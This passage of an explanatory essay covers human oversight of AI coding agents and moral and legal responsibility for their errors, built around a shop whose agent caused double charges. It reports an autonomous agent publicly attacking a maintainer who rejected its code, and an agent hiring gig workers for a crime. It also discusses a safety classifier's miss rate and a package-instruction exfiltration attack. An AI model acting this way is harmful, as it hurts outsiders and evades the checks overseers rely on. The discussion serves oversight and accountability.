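Data from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI, and that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor, so much of it may come from a few very active people. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made together with AI closed without explicit review, and that changes from people with no ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members.

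The firm of twenty would quickly reach its limit. If the engineer keeps her agents busy after the upgrade, and they produce ten changes a day that each take her 45 minutes to review, she will spend seven and a half hours of an eight-hour day reviewing.

The work would also pile up, because some days bring thirteen changes and some reviews take two hours. In the simplest model of a queue, with changes arriving at random and review times varying widely, the average wait before a review begins is

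u / (1 − u) × the average review time

where u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. At ten changes a day, u is 0.94 and the average wait is over 11 working hours. At six a day, it is under an hour. If the firm demanded twenty changes a day, she would have 24 minutes for each and no time for any other work, and she would probably do what the company's reviewers did and approve without comment.

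She can decide beforehand which changes to read closely. If two of the ten touch payments, three alter pages that customers see and five only affect internal reports, reviewing the first five carefully takes three hours and 45 minutes. She can check the other five with tests and an occasional sample. He et al. similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads any more.

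Supervision is tiring as well as slow. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. An engineer who spends seven and a half hours a day reading code she didn't write is probably less alert at five o'clock than at nine.

### Review by a second agent

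A second agent can check each action without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. Anthropic ran it on the same commands as the 1,053 testers. It blocked 937, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during a session.

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. The numbers are small, but the shortfall suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

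Anthropic's evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He doesn't see how auto mode could stop an attack in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to run a helper program that steals data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

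A second agent that reviews finished work may make the same mistakes as the first. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a medical study, says the risks of using one AI system to evaluate another include correlated errors and a tendency to favour output like the evaluator's own. Toloka's finding that rival companies' models failed the same tasks in the same way suggests that using a reviewer from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. A reviewing model can also rely too heavily on its tools, a problem *Trusting the Tool* investigates in models that look for security flaws.

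In the shop, both agents might see that all 212 tests pass and conclude that the refunds work. The second agent will be more useful if it starts from different information. The engineer can give it her dozen refund cases and the payment provider's documentation, withhold the first agent's summary, and have it write its own tests before it sees the code. If she gives it the summary and asks whether the work looks right, it is more likely to miss what the first agent missed.

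### Green's argument against required oversight

Some writers think that requiring a person to oversee a system can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that make people oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm because an official will check its decisions, and afterwards both the agency and the vendor can avoid answering for the harm. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) reports him as adding that overseers often have many cases and tight schedules.

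The same could happen in a small firm. The director might let an agent issue refunds only because the engineer approves each one. If she approves 200 a day and spends a few seconds on each, her approval protects nobody, yet it is the reason the agent has access to the money.

Defenders of oversight can reply that this is an argument against bad oversight. A person can supervise a system properly if she has enough information to see what it is doing, enough time to consider it, the competence to recognise a mistake and the power to stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds two tests. The system has to respond to human reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A manager whom the firm names as responsible, but who can neither understand nor change the system, fails the second. (The EU's AI Act turns some conditions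 of this kind into legal duties.)

The reply is right about many failures. Anthropic's testers saw one line of text among dozens, and the company reviewers in the study by He and colleagues had twice as many changes to read. The engineer who approves 200 refunds a day lacks time, and also information if her screen shows only the amounts. A firm can fix each of these problems.

But the four conditions may not be enough. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study had the images in front of them, knew how to read them and were free to disagree, yet they still did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The test was artificial and its suggestions were wrong unusually often, so it may exaggerate the problem.

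Green proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then win democratic approval. A shop wouldn't seek public approval for how it handles refunds, but it can still require evidence. Rather than assume that the engineer's approval catches mistakes, the director should test whether it does.

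### Signs that oversight is failing

| Sign | Where the firm can see it |
|---|---|
| Approvals arrive within seconds, even for large changes | Approval times in the log, next to the number of lines changed |
| Reviewers almost never refuse anything | The share of requests and changes they refuse each month |
| Reviewers approve more but comment less | The share of approvals with a written comment |
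| A reviewer can't explain a change she approved | Her answer, a day later, when a colleague asks what it does and what could go wrong |
| The backlog vanishes without extra hours | The number of changes waiting, next to the hours spent on review |
| Customers find the faults before the reviewers do | Complaints and repairs |
| Nobody has tried to stop the agent | A drill in which the director disables its account |

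Several of these signs depend on a log, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

None of these signs is conclusive, because a reviewer who rejects nothing may have an excellent agent, and a one-word change deserves a quick approval. The firm can find out how well the engineer reviews by copying the vendor's method in Anthropic's experiment. Over a few weeks, the director has an outside programmer plant ten faults among the changes waiting for review, such as a refund that pays cents instead of euros, and makes sure that none can reach the live shop. If the engineer finds nine, her approval is a useful check. If she finds three, the 95% interval for her detection rate is 11% to 60%, well below the 80% she assumed when she decided that her checks were worth their cost. In that case, the firm should give her fewer changes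 to review, or remove the agent's access to anything that only her approval protects.

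## Deciding who is morally responsible when an agent errs

The engineer releases the upgrade on Monday morning. By four in the afternoon, 40 customers have paid twice for the same order. Whenever the payment provider was slow to respond, the new code treated the charge as failed and sent it again, although the first charge had gone through. According to the library's release notes, programmers should attach a reference number to each charge so that the provider ignores repeats. The agent read the notes but left the number out. All 212 tests still passed, because the test account always responds immediately. The agent watching the live shop raised no alarm, because it was checking for failed payments and these had all succeeded.

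The firm owes the customers their money back, whoever was at fault. It is harder to decide whether anyone deserves blame, and who should explain and apologise.

| | Could they foresee it? | Could they prevent it? | Can they explain it? | Can they put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | She knew the agent failed at about three jobs in ten, but not that it would fail here | Yes, by testing a slow payment or reading the code for charges | She can explain what the code does, but not why the model left the number out | She can repair the code |
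| The director, who manages her | He knew the same failure rate | Yes, by allowing another day for tests | He can explain why the firm relied on an agent | He can approve refunds and apologise |
| The firm | Only as far as its staff could | Yes, through its rules for releases | Yes, if it kept a log | It has the money |
| The model's developer | It knew that its models sometimes omit such safeguards, but nothing about this shop | Only in general, through training and testing | It can explain how it trained the model | It can improve the next model, if it ever hears of the fault |

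Together, these parties can repair the damage, but none of them predicted this particular mistake. The best-known argument that nobody is responsible for such errors starts from the premise that nobody predicted them.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
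2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. If a candle burns a house down, its user is responsible. If it explodes, its maker is.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
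4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Society could avoid the problem by giving up machines that learn, but Matthias thought this unrealistic because simpler ones can't do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since it was sold. Because the system learns by trial and error, the manufacturer couldn't have removed every error beforehand.

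The third premise only partly fits the shop, because the model, unlike the lifts, doesn't change its internal settings while it upgrades the library. But Matthias's other grounds for the premise do apply. Nobody can open a neural network and read a list of what it has or hasn't learned, so the engineer couldn't have looked inside the model for a tendency to forget reference numbers.

She could have read the code, however. The agent gave her an ordinary program, written out line by line, and Matthias regarded such programs as fully open to inspection. She had the most control just before the release, when she could still refuse it. His argument would apply more strongly to an agent that issued refunds directly to customers, because she would have no chance to refuse them beforehand.

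The first premise is more doubtful, because it leaves open what someone has to know to be in control. Matthias considers whether someone could predict a learning machine statistically, for example by knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance. He dismisses this in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility rarely requires a guarantee. If a driver knew that her brakes failed once in every hundred stops, nobody would excuse a crash just because she couldn't have known which stop it would be.

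### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four problems. It calls his the culpability gap, in which harm occurs but every person involved has a legitimate excuse. This gap existed before AI. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which nobody could fairly take all the blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and a component that nobody fully understands.

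In the moral accountability gap, people can't give one another reasons for what they did. If a customer asks the engineer why the shop charged her twice, the engineer can describe the missing number but can't explain why it is missing. The gap matters even when nobody is accusing anyone. A doctor who can't explain an AI system's diagnosis has the same problem, even when the diagnosis is right.

The public accountability gap concerns government, so it doesn't affect the shop. If a city used the same agent to upgrade its parking fine system, residents could demand an explanation from the council, but the people who knew the answer might work for a private contractor that refused to give it.

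The active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong, when people don't see that preventing harm is their job, or see it but lack the skill or will to do it. The engineer may have assumed that the agent would act on the release notes, while the developer's staff assumed that customers would test the agent's work. The director may have known that a payment system needs careful testing and still given in to pressure for a Monday release.

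Separating the gaps helps explain the case of the double charges. Even if everyone had an excuse, someone could still owe an explanation, and someone could still have a duty to test slow payments next time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give practical reasons to care about culpability. If people can routinely avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

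### Accepting a known risk

The simplest reply to Matthias is that whoever knowingly puts an unpredictable system to work accepts the risks. The firm had tested its agent on thirty past jobs and knew that the owners had rejected nine of the results. It therefore knew that some future jobs would fail, even though it couldn't tell which ones. On this view, the engineer and the director are responsible for releasing the agent's work with the checks they had, a decision they both controlled.

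Matthias concedes part of this. He writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for what the lifts do. Whether the two are separate is an old question about negligence that has little to do with computers. Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue more generally in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate about these gaps corresponds to older debates in the theory of responsibility.

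*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) and the book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) deny that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. The shop example gives this view some support. Spending an hour simulating slow payments would have cost the firm about €50. If the test had a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would cost €2,000 to clean up, it was worth €100. The release notes had pointed to the danger, so skipping the test was careless, though not outrageously so. The engineer and the director can share the blame for that even if neither understood the model.

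The reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. Suppose the firm had tested slow payments and released the change to ten customers first, and a rarer fault had then charged 40 people twice. The firm accepted that risk too, but the risk was reasonable, so taking it wasn't wrong. Accepting it gives the firm a reason to pay the refunds but doesn't make anyone guilty.

Some philosophers accept that result. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise, point out that a bridge can also collapse without anyone being to blame. They find this acceptable if society has reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person, and has made failures as rare as technically feasible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. That argument is better suited to choices in which every option wrongs someone,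 such as which patient gets the last ventilator, than to errors in a payment library.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. People know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about what it means for a learning system. The objection is a good one for new and complicated uses of AI. It is weaker for a firm that can do the sum above, although the 5% used there is a guess.

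### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Even if nobody was careless, it would be strange for the firm to tell 40 customers that nobody was responsible for the error. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they aren't to blame.

Goetze compares them to parents. If a young child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents should apologise and help to clean up, even though they did nothing wrong. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, people would think they had failed to grasp something about being a parent. Goetze explains this with "moral entanglement". The parents have shaped how the child behaves, and nobody can say exactly where their influence ends and the child's own conduct begins. That uncertainty gives them a reason to take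 on some of the duties a guilty person would have.

The engineer is entangled with her agent in this sense. She chose it, wrote its instructions and released its code, and nobody can say how far a different instruction would have changed the result. Under Goetze's account, she should feel some regret, help to repair the damage and explain what happened, however careful she was. She can do this without admitting fault. Goetze's earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (2021), distinguishes accepting fault from assuming an obligation and from fulfilling one. The bookkeeper who sends out the refunds fulfils an obligation without implying that she did wrong.

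The difficulty with this account is that so many people are entangled with the same error. The director is also entangled with the double charges, and so are the people who trained the model. Thousands of firms use that model, so its engineers can't apologise to every customer it has inconvenienced. The account also leaves open who should act first.

One could settle that by asking who is best placed to help, though Goetze thinks that being well placed doesn't by itself explain why someone should bear the burden. Entanglement picks out the people with a special reason to respond, and what each of them can do determines how they should respond. In the shop, the director should refund the customers and apologise, while the engineer should repair the code and report the omission to the model's developer. The developer should then look for the same omission in other firms' code, which nobody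 else can do.

### Meaningful human control

A firm can try to arrange the work so that somebody is responsible from the start, instead of sorting out responsibility afterwards. This is the purpose of "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. The system must meet the two tests of oversight already mentioned, by responding to human reasons and being traceable to someone who understands it. That person must also accept that others may hold them responsible for the system, but nobody has to steer it at every moment.

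The relevant reason in the shop is that customers should pay only once. The engineer can test whether the agent responds to this reason by rerunning it on Friday's copy of the shop and telling it that the payment provider sometimes takes thirty seconds to answer. If the agent now adds the reference number, it responds to the reason when it has that information, and the firm's mistake was leaving it out. If the agent ignores the information, it isn't under meaningful control for this kind of work, and the firm should stop using it for payments.

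Tracing leads to the engineer, even though she doesn't know why the model omitted the number. The head of a clinic can't explain every mistake a nurse makes either, but she can know which mistakes are likely and arrange for someone to catch them. If the engineer had left the firm in the spring and the director, who can't read code, had run the upgrade himself, there would be nobody to trace the conduct to. That would hardly excuse him, because he would have created the gap by choosing to run the agent without anyone who understood it.

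This approach answers Matthias better than the other replies do, because it shows that a lack of control is often somebody's decision. But its two conditions don't specify how much understanding is enough, for example when an engineer has twenty changes to review each day and understands each of them a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present the approach as an outline that needs more work.

### An agent with nobody behind it

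Tracing also requires a person who can be found. On 9 February 2026, an agent with the account name crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, an open-source charting library. The agent ran on the OpenClaw platform. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that no person had vouched for the change beforehand. Two days later, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal under the project's standing rule against contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of insecurity.

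The agent had meanwhile submitted a change to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, where contributors recognised the account. SymPy's policy was based on the assumption that a person would be using the AI tool and would be responsible for the contribution. Someone wrote on the project's mailing list that "no human will be held accountable" with an agent like this one.

Presumably someone had set the agent up and left it running, and that person could have foreseen that it might write something offensive to strangers, so it would be reasonable to blame them. At the time, though, the maintainers couldn't tell from the account name whom to ask. Identifying the person responsible is an easier problem to solve than the gap Matthias described, which concerns the nature of control.

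*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines a more serious case, in which an anonymous user's agent hires people through gig-work platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Nobody can establish what the user intended, so the only people who can be held to account may be the workers, who may know nothing of the plan.

Open-source projects can require a named person to answer for a contribution before they accept it. Manita and Amari compared six organisations' policies and found that only those of matplotlib and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, explicitly covered autonomous agents. LLVM requires contributors to read all AI-generated code before they ask for a review and to be able to answer questions about it, which in effect makes tracing a condition of accepting the code. After the incident, Manita proposed an amendment to SymPy's policy, but SymPy closed it without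 adopting it, and the issue he had raised was still open by early May.

Such rules apply only within a project. Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out, but Shambaugh couldn't stop the agent from publishing the blog post elsewhere. Only the person running the agent, or a company hosting it, could have done that. A firm whose agent writes to outsiders should therefore have the agent name the firm and a person who will reply.

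### The moral crumple zone

The person held responsible for an agent's error may be the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how a worker takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the worker absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

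One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room had gone out because the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They misread the situation and reduced the emergency flow of water, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated considered their actions the main reason the fault became a serious accident, but it also found that their training was poor, their procedures unclear and the control room badly designed.

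The shop's engineer had her own reason for caution, since the 212 passing tests showed only that the code did what the tests check. She is named in the document that sets out the agent's authority, and she approved the change on Monday. If the director had demanded twenty changes a day, leaving her 24 minutes to review each, it would be easy but unfair to say afterwards that she should have read the code more carefully.

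This complicates the earlier advice to name an owner for every agent. Naming an owner makes it possible to trace what happened, but it also makes her the obvious person to blame. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have done. If she could have postponed the release for a day without trouble, she bears real responsibility. If the director would have overruled her, or given the job to someone less cautious, most of the responsibility is his. To find out which is true, the firm can check whether she has ever postponed a release and what happened when she did.

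Blaming the nearest person also makes the other gaps worse. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a mistake has a strong reason to keep quiet about how it happened, but the firm needs her account to prevent another.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

All of these approaches assume that someone could, in principle, divide up the responsibility for the double charges. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that with sufficiently autonomous agents this is impossible. They represent people and agents as a network in which each can influence others, and give each of them a share of the responsibility for an outcome. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

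- Attributability: only those whose actions made a difference to the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share has to be larger than some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares have to add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and agents react to one another, as when the engineer corrects the agent's code and the agent revises it. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the fraction of its behaviour that falls outside what a person would approve by the fraction of its beliefs that is independent of its supervisor's. They argue that some outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and that nobody in the loop can predict these with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest autonomy among the loop's agents.

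The rest is short. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share in these outcomes. In a loop with n members, the shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), while completeness requires them to add up to 1. Both can't be true if

Λ > 1 − 1/n

This threshold is the "horizon". For the engineer and one agent, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the two fractions are 0.9 and 0.8, Λ is 0.72. Each of them can then have at most 28% of the responsibility, and the remaining 44% belongs to nobody. More audits don't help unless they also make the agent less autonomous. (The proof never uses non-vacuity.)

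If the engineer only accepts or rejects the agent's finished work, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply. So an engineer who corrects her agent as it works could create a gap that she would have avoided by leaving it alone. This conflicts with the common-sense view that giving feedback increases her control, which is a reason to re-examine the axioms.

The foreseeability bound is the one to reject. If a driver runs a red light with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the bound would limit her to 1% of the responsibility. Most people would hold her fully responsible because she should not have taken the risk. Responsibility depends on whether the risk was justified, and even a small risk can be unjustified.

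The bound also causes problems when no AI is involved. If two engineers wrote the payment code by hand and each saw a 2% chance of double charges, they could bear only 4% of the responsibility between them. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument that legitimate divisions always exist below the threshold avoids this problem by assuming that the probabilities of everyone involved add up to at least 1. They derive this assumption from a legal test of causation, but most accidents are rare, and rare accidents don't satisfy the assumption.

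Completeness is also open to doubt, because it treats responsibility as something to be divided into shares. If two burglars carry a safe out of a house together, each is responsible for the whole theft. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that assigning responsibility to groups might resolve the problem, and that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs to have caused the outcome.

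Their model also allows software to hold shares of responsibility. In one worked example, a physician works in a loop with two AI models, and the system counts as governable because its Λ of 0.175 is well below the threshold of about 0.667. Yet the physician can hold at most 82.5% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 17.5% to the AI models. Anyone who thinks that only people can be responsible would find a gap there too.

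They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this confirms only that the model is internally consistent. The theorem does show that nobody can limit blame by foresight, divide it into shares of a fixed total, and always assign all of it. A firm can avoid that result by dropping the limit based on foresight, which it already had good reason to do.

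### Whether the agent could be responsible

The agent might seem responsible for leaving out the 44% figure. It had read the release notes, and an engineer who read them and omitted the figure would expect criticism.

Goetze considers blaming current systems pointless. Blame shows wrongdoers which moral reasons they ignored, and the discomfort pushes them to do better. Blame can't do either for a system that has no grasp of moral reasons and can't feel bad, so blaming it is like the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Krook considers whether agents should themselves answer for crimes and finds the idea unsatisfying on practical grounds.

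Goetze may be too quick to rule out the first function of blame for software agents. If the engineer tells her agent that it charged 40 people twice, it will probably identify the missing number, agree that this matters and add it. That looks like a response to a reason. But its next run may start without any memory of the conversation, in which case she is the one who has learned from the mistake, and the lesson lasts only if she adds it to the agent's instructions.

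Developers could instead train the model on the error. The computer scientist Thomas Hellström has suggested that systems trained with rewards and penalties might be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that this is closer to retraining a badly raised dog, because the trainer manages the system's behaviour without treating it as a member of the moral community. The reply is fair for present systems, but it doesn't rule out that training could produce more than managed behaviour. People also acquire much of their conscience from praise and punishment before they understand the reasons.

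An agent could repair harm more easily than it could feel guilt. It could send the 40 refunds, but the money would be the firm's. Giving the agent its own €5,000 fund to pay for mistakes would change little, since the firm would just be setting aside its own money for errors. An apology from the agent has a similar problem. Customers want to know that the firm will take more care, and only someone with the power to change how the firm works can promise that. If the agent behind the attack on Shambaugh had apologised, he still would not have known whether the person running it meant to let it happen again.

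Blaming an agent, or asking it to make amends, might be more meaningful if the agent kept its memories, held to its commitments and had something of its own to lose. Until then, a firm that blamed its agent would mostly be excusing itself. Suspending the agent's account after the double charges is still sensible because it protects customers while the engineer looks for the fault, though it doesn't punish anyone.

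## Establishing who is liable in law

The 40 customers can get their money back without settling whether anyone deserves blame, because each of them paid the shop twice for one order. The firm may then have a claim against the company that provides the model, though a much weaker one. The details vary from country to country, but the claims usually look like this:

| Claim | Legal basis | What the claimant has to show | Records |
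|---|---|---|---|
| Customer against the firm, for the second payment | Contract | One order, two payments | Order confirmation, bank statement |
| Customer against the firm, for further losses | Contract or negligence | The firm's mistake, or its lack of care, caused the loss | The bank's notice of a fee, the firm's test results and release log |
| Firm against the provider | Contract | The provider broke a promise in its terms | The terms in force that day, the agent's log |
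| Firm against the provider | Negligence | The provider was careless, and this caused the loss | The model's version, its known faults, the approval of the release |
| Injured person against the provider | Product liability statute | A defect caused harm of a kind the statute covers | Evidence of the defect, medical or repair bills |

### The customers' claim against the firm

A customer who agreed to pay €20 for an order owes only €20. If a firm's software agent charges the customer twice, the firm has to return the second payment however careful it was, so nobody needs to examine the agent's log or the tests run by the firm's engineer. The customer would normally claim from the firm, not the engineer, because employers answer for what their staff do at work.

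A customer needs more proof to recover further losses. If the second charge overdrew her account and her bank charged her €15, she has to show that the shop's mistake caused that fee. If she relies on negligence, she also has to show that the firm took too little care. It would help her that the library's release notes warned about repeated charges and that nobody tested a slow payment. But the firm holds the evidence of what it tested, and she may need a court order to see it.

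### Why software isn't a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The agent owes duties to the principal, and other people can sue the agent. A program can't agree to anything or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, therefore treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

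Treating the agent as a tool leaves the firm using it worse off than if the agent were an employee. If the shop's van driver leaves his route to help a friend move house and hits a parked car, the firm may escape liability by showing that he was on what lawyers call a frolic of his own. It can't use that defence for a tool. The firm's one-page record of the agent's authority is useful inside the firm, but a customer whom the agent charges twice can claim her money back even if the firm had forbidden this in the record.

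A program can also commit its user to a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form binding contracts that no person has reviewed. If the shop were in one of those states and its agent accepted a €90-a-month subscription while looking for a way to test refunds, the shop would probably have to pay.

A company that supplies software, as distinct from the software itself, can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, the vendor of an AI hiring system, was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

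### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for what its software tells customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto at full price and applied for the reduction within days, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

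Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called the argument remarkable, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

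He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care, it hadn't taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His sums contain two slips of C$10, both in the airline's favour.)

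The ruling has little force as precedent. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court. It decided the case on written evidence, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Hedley (2024), writing to other legal academics in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never considered whether an unpredictable system should be treated differently from a web page.

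The airline also relied on its conditions of carriage without producing the relevant part, so Rivers rejected that defence as unproven. A company that produced clear terms at the hearing might do better. Air Canada didn't provide evidence of the reduced fare either, and Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure because the airline was best placed to disprove it. A firm that keeps no records of its agent's work could lose on disputed facts in the same way.

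Even so, Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. Rivers's main reason would apply to any chatbot, since customers can't see how a company produces its answers. The double-charged customers have an easier case than Moffatt did, because they don't have to show that they relied on anything the shop's software told them.

### The firm's claim against the provider

The firm has lost about €2,000, counting the engineer's time, the payment fees and perhaps some customers. The second payments aren't part of that loss, because the firm received the money and only has to return it.

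The firm's contract with the provider probably assigns that loss to the firm. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Burgess (2026) similarly argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for what it does, because anyone who is free to refuse what a supplier offers is responsible for accepting it. This reasoning fits the engineer, who could have refused the code on Monday. It is less fair to a user who can't judge what they are accepting, and a firm of twenty people can't negotiate the terms anyway.

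Such terms settle only which of the two businesses bears the cost. They can't take away the claims of customers who never agreed to them, and they don't bind regulators or prosecutors. Courts in many legal systems won't enforce a clause that excuses deliberate wrongdoing, and under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

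To win a negligence claim, the firm would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care. Many courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The provider would reply that the firm had skipped a €50 test. If a court put 20% of the fault on the provider, the firm would recover €400, which probably wouldn't cover its legal fees.

American courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, without deciding whether the company was liable. In the EU, the firm can't use the new product liability rules, because only natural persons can claim under them. So the firm will most likely bear the €2,000 itself.

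### Records that the other side can't easily dispute

If the firm did sue, it would need to prove which version of the model wrote the code, what the agent had read and who approved the result. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that agents' logs are designed for debugging. Such logs don't establish who made each entry, what order the entries were made in or whether any are missing, so the other side can contest all of it. Their system, designed for fleets of robots, has every participant sign each message and cite the messages it is acting on. It then seals the record so that later changes can be detected. A small firm could get some of this benefit by sending each day's log to an outside storage service that doesn't allow edits.

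Du and Chen's system reports its findings under the four headings of negligence law. In the engineer's case, it would report whether she had a duty to test slow payments (duty), whether she failed to do so (breach), whether the test would have prevented the double charges (causation), and what the charges cost (harm). If she had also forgotten to back up the copy on Friday, she would have broken a rule, but that wouldn't have caused the double charges.

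The system also grades causes. A party scores 1 if changing its conduct alone would have prevented the harm. If two parties each gave a command that would have caused the harm by itself, each scores ½, because both commands would have had to change to prevent it. In the shop, the missing reference number and the missing test could both score 1, because correcting either would have prevented the double charges. The scores needn't add up to 1, so a court that wanted to divide the €2,000 would need some other basis.

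To check a suspected cause, Du and Chen's system reruns the work without it. An exact repeat requires fixed software and settings, and repeated runs of a model hosted on its developer's servers give only statistical evidence. If the engineer gave the same version of the model Friday's copy twenty times and the model left out the reference number in fifteen runs, the firm could still argue that the model had a persistent fault. She should run this test soon, before the provider withdraws that version.

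### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) explicitly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, a principle Rivers thought obvious. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies only to civil claims. The law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow but targeted. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, since claimants must still prove their case and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

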